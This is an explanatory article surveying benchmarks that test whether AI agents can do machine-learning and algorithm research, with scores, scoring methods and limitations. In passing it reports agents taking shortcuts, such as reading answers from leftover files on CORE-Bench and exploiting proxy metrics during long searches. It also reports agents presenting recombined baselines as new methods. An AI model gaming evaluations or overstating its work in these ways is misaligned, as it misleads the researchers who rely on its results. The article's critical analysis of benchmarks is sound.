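| Human gold medallists | 0.74 |
| AIDE with GPT-5 | 1.42 |

The agent's solutions were almost twice as novel as those of the gold medallists, yet only 21.25 percent of its runs reached medal level. The comparison probably understates human originality, because these medal-winning entries date from after the contests closed, when their makers could study everyone else's work. Among people, solutions that earned higher medals were more novel, so new ideas can help in competitions, but the agent's novelty did not bring it the same benefit. In one run on identifying diseases of cassava leaves, it found an unusual approach by its fourth attempt, then refined it until the run ended without any change in accuracy. Counting medals would miss this agent's originality and would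 overstate the research ability shown by a stack of 150 conventional models.

### MLRC-Bench: competitions on open research problems

Harder competitions might test research ability better than Kaggle's do. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) built *MLRC-Bench* from seven contests at recent machine-learning conferences and workshops. They looked for problems that required a new method and that neither a standard algorithm nor a brute-force search over settings could solve. The agent receives a working baseline and must submit its method as code within a larger project. As in Kaggle competitions, it also receives the question, the data and the metric, because organisers need them to rank entrants.

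The agent may edit only the folder that holds its method. It can test versions on development data as it works, and the version with the best development score then runs once on hidden test data. The final score is the share of the distance from the baseline to the best human entry that the agent has covered:

score = 100 × (agent − baseline) / (best human − baseline)

In the machine unlearning contest, for example, the baseline scored 0.0609 and the best human entry 0.0985. An agent that scored 0.0700 would get 24 points, and one that scored below the baseline would get a negative number of points.

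Zhang and colleagues ran five language models in the MLAgentBench scaffold, usually with a limit of 50 steps and five hours, and reported the best of eight trials. The best agent, which used Google's gemini-exp-1206, averaged 9.3 percent in early 2025. Inspect Evals' *MLRC-Bench*, an independent implementation of the benchmark, later repeated the test with GPT-4o.

| Task | Gemini, original | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, Inspect Evals |
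|---|---|---|---|
| Predict rainfall from satellite images | 43.1 | 47.5 | not run |
| Recover the hidden triggers that make a model write malicious code | 12.9 | 10.4 | −0.3 |
| Make a model "unlearn" chosen training examples | 5.6 | −18.0 | −3.4 |
| Merge specialised language models into one | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Predict a shopper's next product | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| Find when actions start and end in a video | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
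| Learn new image classes from a few examples | −1.1 | −4.9 | −2.9 |

Gemini's average depends heavily on the rainfall task and falls to 3.7 without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that agents did well on this task because similar solutions are easy to find online. If so, the highest scores came from the task that least required a new method. Inspect Evals could not run the rainfall task because its data had become unavailable. On the other six tasks, GPT-4o averaged −1.6 in the original study and −1.1 in the Inspect Evals repeat, slightly worse than submitting the baseline unchanged.

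Some of the failures were elementary. In the merging task, an agent using OpenAI's o3-mini proposed replacing the average of the models' parameters with their median. There were only two models to merge, and the median of two numbers is their average. Performance fell slightly, presumably because the agent used a software routine that returns the lower of the two numbers.

These results do not show that agents can do Kaggle but not research. The MLAgentBench scaffold, running GPT-4o, also came last in OpenAI's first tests on MLE-bench, so the same agent did badly on both kinds of competition. Many of its problems were in the engineering. With Gemini, the agent fixed only 17.2 percent of the errors that came up when it ran code, and 11.5 percent of its steps failed because it called a tool incorrectly.

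When Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o ideas from leading papers and top contestants, its average score fell from 5.4 to 3.5. Over repeated trials, however, the human ideas made it more likely to close at least 5 percent of the gap to the best entry. An agent that cannot reliably implement good ideas will score poorly even if it can think of them.

A much better comparison would be to run one of 2026's medal-winning agents on the same seven tasks. But Stanford AIMS Lab's *MLRC-Bench* page lists only seven entrants, the same number the original paper tested. More recent evidence comes from other benchmarks. In February 2026, Garikaparthi and colleagues reported that one agent run had beaten the human reference solution on a task from a paper highlighted at the ICML 2025 conference, though agents could not do this reliably. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (September 2026)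 found that an improved version of AIDE, the scaffold first built for Kaggle, outscored six other agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks. Its lead over the best of them was small compared with the variation between runs, but the result suggests that methods developed for competitions also work on research problems with a fixed metric.

### Judged novelty and measured performance

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a language model could recognise promising research without running it. OpenAI's o1 read each solution's description and code, then rated the solution from 1 to 5 on innovativeness and four other qualities. The correlation between the innovativeness ratings and measured performance was −0.06, effectively zero. The model often gave favourable ratings to agents' solutions that did worse than the baseline.

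The zero correlation does not mean that new ideas are useless, because when most solutions fail to beat the baseline, differences in performance may reflect faulty code more than the ideas behind it. Still, Bhushan and colleagues found much the same a year later with GPT-5, after discarding attempts that did not run. They asked a judge to rate how much each attempt differed from the agent's earlier ones, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of three human annotators (a correlation of 0.73). Increases in novelty from one attempt to the next were almost uncorrelated with increases in score (−0.02). Benchmark designers therefore can't substitute a judge's novelty ratings for measured performance, or assume that a high score implies a novel method.

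### What a high score supports

A high score on MLE-bench is good evidence that an agent can run experiments on a well-specified prediction problem for a day without help and produce a result that would have placed well among human contestants. It is weaker evidence of how the agent would perform on other problems with a fixed metric, especially in specialised fields. *ReX-MLE* (2025), which tested agents on medical-imaging contests, found fundamental limits in their ability to apply expert knowledge.

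Claims about inventing methods need tasks for which known methods are not enough, and a check that the winning method is new and works elsewhere. Claims about choosing questions and interpreting results need a different kind of test, such as the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, which use unpublished papers. For claims about the speed of research, five of Owen's eight interviewees recommended measuring how much more researchers accomplish with AI tools. OpenAI already combines several kinds of evidence. Its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2-Codex lists four tests of AI self-improvement, which use 30 MLE-bench competitions, code changes from the company's own projects, replications of papers and a set of questions called OpenAI-Proof Q&A.

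The *MLE-bench* paper predicted in 2024 that a model able to solve a large fraction of the benchmark could probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks. Agents have since scored above 70 percent on it, but OpenAI still describes its automated intern as working on well-defined tasks under human direction. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), doubts that AI can come to improve itself "simply by hill climbing at scale", meaning by raising a fixed score one step at a time. He is "very open", however, to the possibility that current limits on agents' judgement and creativity will shift quickly.

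## How can a benchmark test whether an agent can devise algorithms?

An algorithm is a procedure that solves every instance of a problem, such as the steps for sorting any list of names. Carrying out a known algorithm means following its steps on one particular list, and implementing it means writing code that works on any list. Devising an algorithm means finding a procedure that nobody has supplied, ideally one that runs faster or gives better answers than existing ones. An agent can win a Kaggle medal by implementing known methods well, but machine-learning research depends partly on new algorithms, such as better ways to train a network.

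Programming contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) test the ability to devise algorithms in a limited way. Contestants must work out an efficient algorithm, but the people who set the problem already have one. AI systems now outscore the best human contestants. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron model scored 535.4 out of 600 at IOI 2026 under the contestants' time limits, while the top human scored 498.27. At the 2026 finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. To test whether an agent can go beyond what people already know, a benchmark must give higher scores to solutions that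 are better than the best known one.

### What MLGym added

MLGym-Bench, the set of 13 tasks in MLGym, was an early attempt to include such problems. Nathani and colleagues compared it with five earlier benchmarks, including MLE-bench, MLAgentBench and RE-Bench, and argued that the field lacked three things:

- algorithmic tasks, which require new algorithms for problems in areas such as game theory;
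- open-ended research, meaning problems that researchers have not fully solved and that allow many different solutions;
- flexible outputs, so that an agent can submit a trained model or a piece of code instead of a file of predictions.

MLE-bench accepts submissions only as CSV files, a format that suits a contest about dog breeds but can't represent a strategy for playing a game. Each MLGym task has its own evaluation script, which the agent can read but not change.

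The other two are matters of degree. Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that MLAgentBench already included recent research challenges and tasks on speeding up code. They claim MLGym-Bench is the first to require research on algorithms in several domains at once, but almost half of its tasks are familiar prediction problems, including CIFAR-10.

The table gives each task's baseline and the best score that any of five models reached in four runs. All the agents used the same scaffold, adapted from a software-engineering agent, and had at most 50 steps.

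| Task | Measure | Baseline | Best score, February 2025 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict house prices | R² (1 is perfect) | 0.880 | 0.931 | o1-preview |
| Classify CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy | 49.7% | 89.5% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Classify pictures of clothing | Accuracy | 78.3% | 94.5% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Write captions for photographs | BLEU (overlap with human captions) | 0.279 | 0.298 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
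| Judge whether one sentence follows from another | Accuracy | 52.5% | 83.8% | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Train a small language model | Loss (lower is better) | 4.673 | 3.966 | o1-preview |
| Find the way through a maze | Average return | 15.7 | 48.6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Drive a car up a steep hill | Average reward | 33.8 | 96.3 | o1-preview |
| Play the arcade game Breakout | Average score | 48.8 | 71.4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
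| Speed up a 3-SAT solver | Seconds (lower is better) | 16.16 | 13.65 | o1-preview |
| Play the Prisoner's Dilemma | Average reward | 2.372 | 2.632 | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Play Battle of the Sexes | Average reward | 1.023 | 1.444 | o1-preview |
| Play Colonel Blotto | Average reward | −0.248 | 0.576 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

The maze, car and Breakout tasks use reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The starter code uses PPO, a standard training algorithm. An agent could replace PPO with a better algorithm, but it could also keep PPO and adjust its settings.

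In the game tasks, the agent writes a function that takes the moves so far and returns the next one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. In Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different venues. In Colonel Blotto, each player divides troops among several battlefields and tries to win more of them than the opponent.

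These games require less invention than they may appear to, because the opponent is a fixed program that makes largely random choices, and the agent may read its code. Nathani and colleagues say the tasks therefore measure how well a model understands code and exploits the opponent's strategy. Finding the best reply to a known opponent is a standard calculation. In Battle of the Sexes, three of the five models scored between 1.442 and 1.444, which suggests they had nearly reached the maximum. A tournament against unknown opponents, which the researchers planned to add, would be harder to solve by calculation.

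### The 3-SAT task

3-SAT is one of the central problems of computer science. Its input is a logical formula made of clauses, each with three parts, such as:

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d) and (not b or not c or d)

Each letter stands for a variable that is either true or false. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Setting both b and d to true works here, because each clause then has at least one true part. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible choices, so checking them one by one could take about a million billion steps for 50 variables.

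The solver in MLGym uses DPLL, a method from the early 1960s that avoids most of these checks. It picks a variable, guesses a value and simplifies the formula. If a clause has only one part left that could be true, the solver sets that part to true. If it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and tries the other value.

The order of the guesses can change the running time enormously. In the formula above, a solver that first sets b to true and then d to true finishes at once. A solver that first sets d to false and then b to true reaches a contradiction, because the third clause then requires c to be true and the fourth requires it to be false. In a large formula, a bad early guess can waste millions of steps before the solver undoes it.

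The agent may change only the heuristic, the rule that picks the next variable. The rest of the solver is in a file that the agent can read but not edit. The starting heuristic picks the next variable at random. The score is the total wall-clock time the solver takes on 100 randomly generated formulas.

The best agent, which used o1-preview, cut the time from 16.16 to 13.65 seconds, about 16 percent. This didn't require a new idea, since textbooks have described much better rules than random choice for decades, such as preferring variables that appear in many short clauses. To show that it had devised something new, an agent would have to beat those rules too.

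Clock time is also an imperfect measure. It rightly includes the time the heuristic takes to run, since a rule is useless if it takes too long to choose. But it depends on the machine, and a solver that needs only 0.16 seconds per formula may spend much of that time on routine work that no heuristic can remove. Reporting the number of guesses alongside the time would help distinguish a better rule from faster code.

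### Tuning without new ideas

Nathani and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could improve on the baselines, "usually by finding better hyperparameters", which are settings, such as the learning rate, chosen before training. The agents did not produce new algorithms or network designs. The scores alone could not have shown this, because a gain from tuning counts the same as a gain from a new algorithm.

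Most later scores on the suite come from an attempt to use it for training. *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) used GPT-5 to generate 555 new tasks in MLGym's format, then trained small Qwen3 models on records of GPT-5 working through them. Average scores on MLGym-Bench rose by 5.7 to 9.1 percent across models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Much of the improvement came from producing valid solutions more often. The untrained models tended to get stuck repeating edits that did not work.

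Some individual results are hard to believe. The trained 8-billion-parameter model apparently reached 100 percent accuracy in two of its three runs on CIFAR-10, better than even the best published classifiers. In a related experiment, the average reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma was exactly 5, about twice what the strongest models earned in 2025 against a partly random opponent. These results seem more likely to come from an evaluation error or a shortcut by the agent than from a breakthrough.

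The 3-SAT times illustrate the problem with clock time. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model averaged 11.62 seconds, faster than any model in 2025 and faster than the same model after training (12.92 seconds). In other experiments by Cai and colleagues, similar small models took 17 to 19 seconds. Without the random heuristic's time on the same machine, these times do not show whether any model found a better rule.

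### Ruling out the easier routes

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) is designed so that agents gain little from tuning. Each of its 140 tasks asks for a better version of one component, such as an optimiser or a training objective, and the agent can edit only the code for that component. The benchmark fixes settings that all methods share, such as the number of training epochs, and caps model size where an agent could otherwise increase it. In tests without the cap, some agents beat the best human method just by submitting larger models.

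Every task has at least three strong human methods as baselines, including the best one the team could reproduce, so an agent gains little by recalling a published technique. The agent's method must also do well in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. The task score is the geometric mean across settings, so a single failure lowers it sharply. A method that scores 80, 80 and 5 gets about 32, compared with an ordinary average of 55.

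On each measure, the worst baseline scores 0 and the best scores 50. The best human methods averaged 42.6 over the whole benchmark, rather than 50, because no single method is best on every measure. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 36.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9 and GPT-5.4 27.8. These agents had at most 20 actions and three test runs per task, whereas people developed the human methods over much longer periods. At least one agent outscored the human methods in four of the 12 research areas. The largest lead was in optimisation and theory, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50.1 and the human methods 41.3.

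Lyu and colleagues also compared prompts asking for a scientific innovation with prompts asking for engineering improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well with both, while the weaker models did better with the engineering prompt, which left them free to tune. Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the baselines and presented the result as new. Much human research does this too, but the experts also noted that when agents did include a new component, they rarely explained why it should help.

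### ALE-Bench and contests without a known best answer

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) instead uses problems where nobody can compute the best answer. It contains 40 past problems from the AtCoder Heuristic Contests, which cover tasks such as routing, planning and controlling several robots. In one problem, a program has two seconds to choose a given number of orders from a large set, each with a pickup and a delivery point, and plan a route that collects each item before dropping it off. Shorter routes score better.

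The agent submits a program, and the grader runs it on hidden inputs. During the session, the agent can test versions, generate new inputs and view pictures of what its program does. The tasks come from contests that lasted either about four hours or one to two weeks and usually attracted around 1,000 people. The benchmark converts the agent's rank among these contestants into a performance rating, similar to a chess rating, that usually falls between 0 and 3,500.

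In mid-2025, without a long period of refinement, OpenAI's o3 averaged 1,044, compared with 1,260 for human contestants. No model in the main comparison reached 2,000 on any problem, while people did so in 8.5 percent of their entries. Those scores were soon out of date. Sakana AI, which built ALE-Bench with AtCoder, has entered its own agent in live contests, where the problems are new, so there are no published solutions to recall. The agent came 21st among more than 1,000 people in May 2025, as the company reported in *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. In December 2025 it won a four-hour contest against 804 people.

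The winning program is an example of devising an algorithm. Contestants had to plan 500 steps of production with machines that make apples, machines that make those machines, and so on. The problem setter expected them to build a plan with a greedy method, which takes whatever looks best at each step, or a related search method, and then refine it by simulated annealing. Simulated annealing makes random changes, keeps the improvements and sometimes accepts a worse plan to avoid getting stuck.

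Sakana AI's agent used the same outline with two additions. Its greedy method gave machines a "virtual power", treating them as valuable before they produced anything. Its annealing could rebuild large parts of the plan at once instead of changing one step at a time, and these large changes contributed significantly to the score.

Sakana AI calls this a novel algorithm and evidence of original scientific discovery. The experts it consulted were impressed, but Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests at AtCoder, pointed out that the human runner-up had also used large changes to the plan. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had not foreseen the agent's annealing method, but he thought that people were still better at the greedy part and that the agent's advantage was the number of its trials. The agent made 4,773 calls to two language models, which cost about $1,300 in total. It therefore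 found a method that was new to the problem's author by combining known techniques and testing many versions. Its record was also uneven, and even after the win its overall rating placed it 66th among active contestants.

### Faster programs: AlgoTune and KernelBench

A benchmark can also score an algorithm by how much faster it produces the same answers as an existing program. AlgoTune, released in 2025, has 154 tasks from mathematics, science and computing, such as factorising a matrix or solving an optimisation problem. Each comes with a test of whether an answer is correct and a working reference program built on a widely used library. The agent's score is the speed-up, which is the reference program's running time divided by that of the agent's program.

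In the first tests, the best agent's average speed-up was 1.72. The designers found that the gains came from surface changes, such as calling a faster library function or compiling slow Python code, and that the models did not discover new algorithms. Surface changes and better algorithms can't be told apart by the speed-up on a single input size. Timing the programs on increasingly large inputs would help, because compiling code typically gives a roughly constant speed-up, while the speed-up from a better algorithm can grow with the input.

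KernelBench applies the same principle to GPU code. A kernel is a small program that performs an operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a GPU. The benchmark has 250 tasks at three levels: single operations, short sequences of operations and whole neural networks. For each task, the model receives code in PyTorch, the library that most researchers use to build networks, and must write a faster version that gives the same outputs. The score, fast_p, is the share of all tasks for which the new code is correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch. If 60 of the 250 programs are correct and faster than PyTorch, and 20 of those are more than twice as fast, fast₁ is 24 percent and fast₂ is 8 percent.

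In early 2025, the best models tested beat PyTorch on fewer than 20 percent of the tasks. Several generations of models have come out since then, so that figure is useful mainly as a starting point.

Lyu and colleagues classify KernelBench as a benchmark that does not require a new method. This seems right for most of its tasks, where known tricks such as merging two operations into one are enough. But a faster kernel can also contain a new algorithmic idea. FlashAttention, an influential advance in language-model engineering, computes the same result as ordinary attention but processes it in blocks, so the GPU doesn't have to store a very large table of intermediate values. An agent that found something comparable would get a high score on KernelBench, but the score alone would not show that the agent had discovered something new.

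### Do small games and solvers tell us about machine-learning research?

These results may be weak evidence of how well an agent can do machine-learning research. A SAT solver doesn't learn from data, and the games in MLGym last 20 rounds. More importantly, testing an idea in these tasks takes seconds, so an agent can try thousands of versions and keep the best, as Sakana AI's did. A researcher testing a new optimiser for large language models may be able to afford only a few full training runs, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a larger one.

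Defenders can reply that these tasks test ideas more directly than Kaggle does. The agent has no data to clean or large network to train, so less of its score depends on routine engineering. ALE-Bench needs only ordinary processors, so it is inexpensive to repeat. Its problems also leave room for improvement after an agent beats every human contestant.

Evidence from MLS-Bench partly supports both sides. The three models that did best in optimisation and theory were also the top three in AI for science, which includes tasks on proteins and weather. A benchmark of optimisation problems might therefore rank models in roughly the right order. But it would be a poor guide to how they compare with people. Claude Opus 4.6 was almost nine points ahead of the human methods in optimisation and theory, but 15 points behind them in AI for science.

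Lyu and colleagues also tested whether more trials would be enough. On simpler tasks, sampling more ideas and running more experiments often raised the best score, but the gains soon levelled off. On a complex deep-learning task, agents never reached the best human method. When an evolutionary search had access to only two of a task's three settings, its scores on those two held steady or rose while its score on the hidden one fell. Trying many versions works well when the score measures exactly what the researcher wants, as it does in a routing contest. In machine learning, a quick experiment usually measures only a proxy for what the researcher wants, and a long search can exploit the difference.

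### The 3-SAT discovery of October 2026

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a refutation by its AI of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (The New York Times, 2026) reported. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem MLGym had used as a small exercise. It says that for some constant δ greater than zero, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT formula with n variables in fewer than 2^(δn) steps, and most computer scientists had believed it. The refutation shows that for every δ greater than zero, however small, there is an algorithm that needs fewer steps once the formula is large enough. The result came with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

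Anthropic had reached the same result separately. According to its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, ten days before OpenAI's release. AI can therefore devise an important algorithm.

The algorithm is stronger evidence of originality than any benchmark score in this section. The models could not have copied it, because nobody had published such an algorithm and most experts thought none existed. A proof also covers every possible formula, whereas MLGym times its solver on 100 formulas.

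MLGym's 3-SAT task would probably not have detected the discovery of a subexponential algorithm. The agent may change only the rule for choosing variables, so it could submit a different algorithm only by hiding a second solver inside that rule. Even then, the new algorithm might be slower than random guessing on small formulas. Suppose, for illustration, that one algorithm takes 2^(0.4n) steps and a subexponential one takes 2^(100√n). The second is faster only when n exceeds 62,500, and at that size both need about 2^25,000 steps, far more than any computer could perform. Such a discovery would change what computer scientists know about the problem without necessarily making any solver faster in practice.

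However, we can't tell from a discovery alone how many other open problems the model tried and failed to solve, how much computing power it used, or whether a commercially available model could do the same in a day. A benchmark with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed budget can measure these things, and can be run again on each new model. It can also cover research questions that can't be settled by proof, such as whether a new optimiser trains better language models. To answer these, an agent has to design experiments and interpret the results.

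An open problem can also be used only once to test discovery. The subexponential algorithm is now public, along with simpler versions of it, and future models will learn it from their training data. A benchmark that required it next year would test whether they could implement a known algorithm.

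## What happens when tasks are made from published research papers?

Machine-learning conferences accept thousands of papers a year, so a designer who makes tasks from papers can keep replacing old problems with new ones. Each paper comes with a question, data, a measure of success and a known result. Recent papers also reduce the risk of contamination, because a model can't have learned a method published after its training data ended.

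Suppose a paper introduces a training method that raises a classifier's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent. A designer can turn it into three different tasks:

- **Reproduction:** the agent gets the paper, with or without its code, and has to obtain the 85 percent itself.
- **Improvement:** the agent gets a score to beat, usually with working code. The score may be the older method's 80 percent or the new method's 85.
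- **Withheld method:** the agent gets the older method's code but not the paper, and has to find its own way from 80 towards 85 percent.

Reproduction tests whether an agent can carry out research that somebody else designed. The other two tasks require the agent to improve on a starting result, so their difficulty depends heavily on how good that result is.

### Rerunning a paper's code: CORE-Bench

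*CORE-Bench* (2024) has 270 tasks made from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, with three levels of difficulty for each paper. The agent has to run the paper's code and answer questions about the results. At the Hard level, it receives the code, the data and the README file, but no ready-made software environment and no script that runs everything. It must work out which packages to install and which programs to run, in what order.

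In September 2024, CORE-Agent, an agent designed for the benchmark, scored 60 percent at the easiest level. A year later, it scored only 35.6 percent at the Hard level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.7 percent with GPT-5, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). By June 2026, CORE-Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 had solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version of the Hard level, and several agents using GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.4 had solved 38, according to *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

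Better models explain only part of this rise. GPT-5 scored 26.7 percent in 2025 but 84.6 percent on the corrected tasks when run in Codex CLI, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 94.9 percent in Codex CLI but only 51.3 percent in CORE-Agent. The low 2025 scores therefore probably understated what the models could already do with a better scaffold.

The corrections mattered too. Nadgir and colleagues found 15 tasks with errors, such as wrong reference answers, and 20 that allowed shortcuts. In some of those 20, the agent could read the answer in a file left over from an earlier run instead of running the experiment. These faults had been hard to notice while agents were failing at earlier steps. The team also tested Codex CLI on 19 tasks from a different mix of fields, including physics, engineering and economics, and two versions of the agent solved them all.

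However, all of these agents were rerunning code that works. The original tasks came from Code Ocean, a site where researchers publish code in runnable packages, and the designers included only papers whose results they could reproduce. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) calls this selection a major limitation, because in some fields more than half of attempts to reproduce published results fail even with the original data and code. A perfect score on CORE-Bench therefore does not show that an agent can recognise a result that doesn't hold up. REPRO-BENCH tests this ability by including social-science papers with weak results and asking the agent to rate each paper's reproducibility from 1 to 4.

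Agents were also poor at judging their own work on CORE-Bench. In repeated runs with five OpenAI models, they solved 93 percent of the tasks but reported an average confidence of only 32.1 percent. Their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a researcher could not use it to decide which results to check. Agents still saved time in a small randomised experiment with 20 papers, where people who worked with an agent took less than half as long to reproduce the results as people who worked alone. The true saving was probably larger, because a fifth of the solo attempts reached the three-hour limit.

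### Rebuilding the experiments from the text: PaperBench

*PaperBench*, which OpenAI released in April 2025, uses 20 papers that the 2024 ICML conference selected for special presentation (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). The agent receives a paper and a list of clarifications from its authors, and must write all the code for the experiments itself. The agent may search the web but not use the authors' code or anyone else's replication. The clarifications make the task easier than most real replications, because a paper alone may leave out settings that affect the result.

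The agent must also supply a script that runs everything. After the attempt ends, the benchmark runs this script on a new machine, so an agent can't get credit for results it merely typed into a file. For grading, the team worked with an author of each paper to break the replication down into a tree of requirements, which took several weeks per paper. The 20 trees end in 8,316 individual requirements, each marked as passed or failed. There are three kinds, illustrated here by a paper on predicting which examples a language model will forget:

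- **Code development:** the agent has written code to generate the model's predictions on a particular test set.
- **Execution:** the script has tested a version of the method with one component removed.
- **Result match:** the recorded scores show that removing the component makes the predictions worse, as the paper reported.

Each branch of the tree gets the weighted average of the scores below it. Suppose a paper has two main contributions, with weights of 3 and 1. The first requires the agent to write the code, run it and match the paper's result, and these requirements have weights of 1, 1 and 2. An agent that writes and runs the code but gets a different result scores 50 percent on that contribution. If it never attempts the second contribution, it scores 37.5 percent on the whole replication, although it has not reproduced any result. A PaperBench score therefore measures progress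 towards a replication and can't be read as the share of findings replicated.

Expert grading took tens of hours per paper, so the team uses a language model as the judge. With OpenAI's o3-mini, judging one attempt costs about $66. The team compared this judge with human experts using the F1 score, which combines the share of true passes the judge finds with the share of its passes that are correct. The judge scored 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random marking.

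The best agent in the first tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and averaged 21.0 percent. On three of the papers, machine learning PhD holders and students scored 41.4 percent after 48 hours, taking the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6 percent. The agents' scripts ran for an average of only 5.5 minutes of the 12 hours allowed, which suggests that few agents had set up the full experiments. These figures are 20 months old and, given how quickly scores rose on CORE-Bench, are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

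Starace and colleagues also offer a cheaper version that grades only the code, without running it. Scores on the two versions correlate weakly (0.48 for o1), so code that looks right is limited evidence that an experiment will work.

### Improving on classic methods: FML-bench

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in October 2025, gave agents eight problems from basic machine-learning research. Each problem starts from a well-known method in a public research codebase. The designers chose methods that left plenty of room for improvement. They tested AIDE, Claude Code and The AI Scientist, which pursues many ideas in parallel. The table gives the best result any of these agents reached.

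| Problem | Baseline method | Measure | Baseline | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalising to changed data | Ordinary training | Accuracy | 0.225 | 0.504 |
| Learning from few examples | Prototypical Networks | Accuracy | 0.655 | 0.823 |
| Learning from unlabelled images | MoCo | Accuracy | 0.756 | 0.860 |
| Learning new classes without forgetting old ones | Synaptic Intelligence | Accuracy | 0.271 | 0.781 |
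| Estimating the effect of a treatment | DragonNet | Error (lower is better) | 1.145 | 0.955 |
| Resisting poisoned training data | DP-InstaHide | Defence score | 0.485 | 0.963 |
| Hiding who was in the training data | Wide-ResNet | Attack AUC (0.5 is ideal) | 0.811 | 0.175 |
| Treating groups equally | Adversarial debiasing | Difference in error rates (lower is better) | 0.379 | 0.039 |

Agents beat every baseline, but at least two of these gains are doubtful. The generalisation task uses coloured digits that belong to one of two classes, so an accuracy of 0.504 is about what a program would get by always giving the same answer. Two agents got exactly this score, which makes that explanation likely. In the privacy task, an attacker tries to tell whether an example was in the training data, and an AUC of 0.5 means the attacker is only guessing. At 0.175, the attacker is usually wrong and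 could reach 0.825 by reversing every guess, slightly better than it did against the baseline. The benchmark treated a lower AUC as better, so this was ranked as the top result.

The first version also took each agent's best test score from as many as 300 attempts, which makes luck look like improvement. In a second *FML-bench* paper, published in May, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) corrected this by showing agents only validation scores. They expanded the benchmark to 18 tasks in ten fields and ran six agents with the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor. Each agent had three attempts at each task, with 100 experiments per attempt.

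Agents beat the baseline at least once in 104 of the 108 pairings of an agent with a task. The average gain, measured as a share of the distance between the worst and best possible scores, was 0.193 for the second version of The AI Scientist, which searches a tree of ideas in four stages. Autoresearch, a far simpler agent that keeps a change only if it improves the score, gained 0.192. Meta's agent, AIRA, tied for last on this measure, although it had outscored AIDE on Kaggle tasks. The ranking may be unfair to some agents because the researchers had replaced those agents' own editing tools.

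The second study also weakened the first study's conclusion that agents do better when they try a greater variety of programs. In the first study, greater variety was associated with better results on five of the eight tasks, but each task had only 15 runs. Across 324 runs in the second study, the same measure of variety had a correlation of just 0.09 with the gain, too small to distinguish from chance. Agents that improved on the baseline early tended to finish with larger gains.

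### Improving on the paper's own result: DeltaML-Bench

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026), released in August, tests whether agents can beat recently published methods, which is harder than beating a method that has been standard for years. For each task, the agent receives a paper from 2024 or later, with its code and data, and must improve on the paper's reported score. There are 48 tasks: 23 on images, nine on tables and other data, eight on time series, seven on graphs and molecules, and one on summarising text.

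The team tested two models from 2025 in two scaffolds, a general-purpose agent called Modular and the team's own ARG, which searches a tree of solutions. The table gives the percentage of runs that beat the published score.

| Model | Modular, 6 hours | ARG, 6 hours | Modular, 12 hours | ARG, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.5 | 30.2 | 22.9 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 | 9.4 | 33.9 | 15.6 | 49.0 |

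The 49 percent success rate against recent research includes any gain, however small. Training results vary with chance factors such as a network's starting weights. If a paper reports a typical result, rerunning its method unchanged would beat that result about half the time. Requiring a gain larger than the normal variation between runs would make the success rate more informative.

GPT-5 with ARG improved on the published scores by about 10 percent on average, so not all of the gains are luck. But the five best tasks supplied between 58 and 98 percent of the total improvement, depending on the agent and time limit. No run improved on any of the three papers that used the CIFAR image collections, which researchers have worked on for more than 15 years. GPT-5 with ARG succeeded in every run on a task about predicting drug toxicity, where the baseline was an older kind of recurrent network.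 The results may therefore reflect the strength of each paper's method as much as the agent's ability.

### Matching the best published score: AIRS-Bench

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, February 2026) gives the agent a problem, a dataset and a metric, but no code. Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues compare the agent's score with the best published score they could find. The agent isn't told that score or how anyone achieved it. The 20 tasks come from 17 papers. Nine involve answering questions about text, comparing passages or classifying them, five concern molecules and proteins, three are forecasting problems, two involve computer code, and one consists of mathematical word problems.

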